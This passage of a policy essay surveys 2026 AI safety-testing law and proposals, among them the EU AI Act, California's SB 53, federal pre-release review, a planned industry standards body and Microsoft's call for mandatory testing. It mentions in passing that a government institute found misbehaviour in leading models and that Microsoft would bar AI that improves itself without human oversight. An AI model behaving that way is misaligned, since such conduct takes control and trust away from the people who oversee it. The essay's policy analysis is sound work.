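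The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The results differed this much even though the requirement was simple and the evidence was on public websites. A law that requires a test can therefore achieve as little as a voluntary code if nobody competent checks whether companies obey it.

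### What the law required in December 2026

Most AI laws mainly require companies to run tests and produce documents, while older laws, such as those on discrimination and product liability, mainly require them to avoid bad outcomes.

| Law | Test | Document | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring audit law | Yearly bias audit by an independent auditor | Published summary and notice to candidates | No minimum ratio |
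| EU AI Act, high-risk products | Tests against measures and thresholds that the company sets beforehand | Technical file, instructions and logs | "Appropriate" accuracy, without a number |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Model documentation and reports of serious incidents | Risks assessed and reduced, without a pass mark |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Safety framework, a report on each new model and incident reports | None, but the company must follow its framework |
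| US employment discrimination law | None | Hiring records | No unjustified disadvantage to a protected group, even an unintended one |

The EU's AI Act classes software for hiring, lending and some medical devices as high-risk. Companies that make it will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check their data for bias, keep a person in control and monitor the product after release. The Act therefore makes much of ethics by design a legal duty, but for most high-risk uses, including hiring, the company makes the first judgement of its own compliance and signs a declaration.

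Those duties are not yet in force. The Act originally applied them from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

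California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and report serious safety incidents to the state. If a company breaks its own framework, the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

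This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it may also encourage companies to promise less. A company can face a penalty for running two rounds of outside testing after promising three, but not for promising one and running one. A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

Ziosi credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But a year after it passed, California still had basic choices to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports. It also needed more people and organisations able to assess models. The law is better suited to gathering evidence than to preventing a particular release.

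A federal executive order in June set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and explicitly avoided a licensing system, according to Fortune (2026). The order asks developers for access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October article on the government's "de facto" licensing system.

The government has nevertheless stopped releases. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export-control law in June to withdraw two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions have since eased. Smith called the interventions "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Unless officials disclose their standard, developers can't design tests to meet it and outsiders can't tell whether it was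 the same for both companies.

These laws leave wide gaps. The health chatbot is too small and too ordinary to be covered by SB 53 or the federal review, although it could give thousands of people the wrong dosage advice. In the United States, the main legal pressure to test it would come from liability and any applicable medical device rules.

### What companies asked for in 2026

Thomas (2026) proposed an industry regulator for frontier AI in April and recounts that Google adopted a version of the idea in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own proposal on 14 July, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms and is funded by them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

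Under his plan, an industry-funded body of independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) notes that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it, although the last two are usually bitter rivals. The Trump administration considered a similar body. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it would answer to the same commission as FINRA.

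The government then delayed its part, which Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

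As of late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Nobody had explained how it would enforce the standards.

The plan relies on FINRA's name recognition but leaves out its most important feature. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that FINRA can discipline and expel members, while the commission reviews its rules and keeps authority over major decisions. An AI body without those powers would be more like Responsible Care. Certified auditors would be better than companies auditing themselves, but only if a bad audit had consequences.

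King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement, and that this partly explains the chemical association's gentle approach. A Lawfare article supporting a regulator with legal powers argues that AI companies will keep giving up some safety to stay competitive until they have a lawful way to coordinate.

A developer may want more pre-release testing and still refuse to do it before its rival does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra month of testing would save each of two developers $40 million in later losses. The delay would cost a developer $100 million if its rival launched on time, but only $10 million if both waited. Each would therefore gain $30 million if both tested, but lose $60 million if it tested alone. A binding rule solves this problem because, unlike with a voluntary promise, neither developer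 can drop out.

*Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Musk wants leading American and Chinese companies to run shared safety tests on one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have reason to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a company that will soon be testing their own models. Amazon was less specific that month. It told Reuters that companies should release models only when they are safe and fully tested (*Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026), but it did not call for a slowdown.

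Microsoft went furthest. On 8 December its president, Brad Smith, called for a federal law in the first half of 2027. He said voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes three layers of testing: by the developer, by qualified outsiders and, for the most serious risks, by the government. It would make government testing before release mandatory at the "true frontier".

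Microsoft also wants officials to be able to halt a release they consider too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. Its proposal would bar private companies from AI designed to break encryption and AI that improves itself without meaningful human oversight.

Smith's position has changed less than it seems. Fortune (2023) reported in May 2023 that he wanted a new agency and licences for the most powerful models. His February 2026 remark that companies don't need laws was about child safety and jobs, and the December plan concentrates on frontier models. Someone could hold all three views, but together they would leave companies to decide for themselves how a chatbot should talk to a child, while the government tested for cyberattacks.

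### Can governments do the testing?

A common objection to mandatory testing is that governments don't know how to do it. Smith himself told Fortune in July that "the government doesn't have the tools it needs". In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. Li reports that some people working on the new industry body doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests.

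The objection is a good reason to spend more on testers, but not to do without them. The UK's AI Security Institute has found misbehaviour in leading models that their developers then investigated. However, its test in July 2026 also showed that state testers can make serious mistakes. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let the British and American agencies examine their models before release. Governments can therefore gain testing experience before a law requires them to use it.

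Regulators will depend on companies for access and much of their knowledge. Microsoft argues that regulators should build on existing industry practice but keep authority over requirements and important decisions. That division is sensible in principle, but officials who learn everything from the companies they supervise may come to share the companies' idea of an acceptable risk. Permanent technical staff and the right to run tests the developer hasn't seen would reduce this danger.

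### Small companies and incumbents

Testing costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. A $2 million test programme takes 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $1 billion a year, and 20% if it earns $10 million. SB 53 deals with this by placing its main duties only on large developers. Constantin reports that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet.

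A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is. A small developer can release a model that helps attackers, and if the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies. It would be more consistent to choose tests based on a model's capabilities than on its developer's size, and to subsidise them for developers that can't afford them. A short, cheap test could first identify which models need the expensive ones.

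Rules can also protect the companies that help write them. Li reports fears that the planned standards body could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who might have little say in the standards. Its founders would help decide what counts as a frontier model and what makes one safe. Even in good faith, they might choose the tests they already run, and a competitor with a different but equally safe design would then have to pay for changes that the founders don't need to make. Microsoft also competes with several of the developers whose models would be tested first under a frontier law.

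Giving an industry body legal powers makes this problem more serious. The Cato Institute warns that if a company needed certification to release a model, a private body could shut it out of the market with one decision. It also argues that the US Constitution limits how far Congress can give such power to private parties. Thomas's proposal partly addresses these concerns. Membership would be mandatory, but a government agency could direct the body or veto its actions (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

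A small developer would also need protection in ordinary cases that never reach the agency's leaders. It should be able to see the standard before it starts training, get the results of any test it fails, with reasons, and appeal to officials who don't work for its competitors. Those rights would help large companies too. Anthropic had two models withdrawn in June under a law written for exports, and there was no published safety standard it could have tested them against beforehand.
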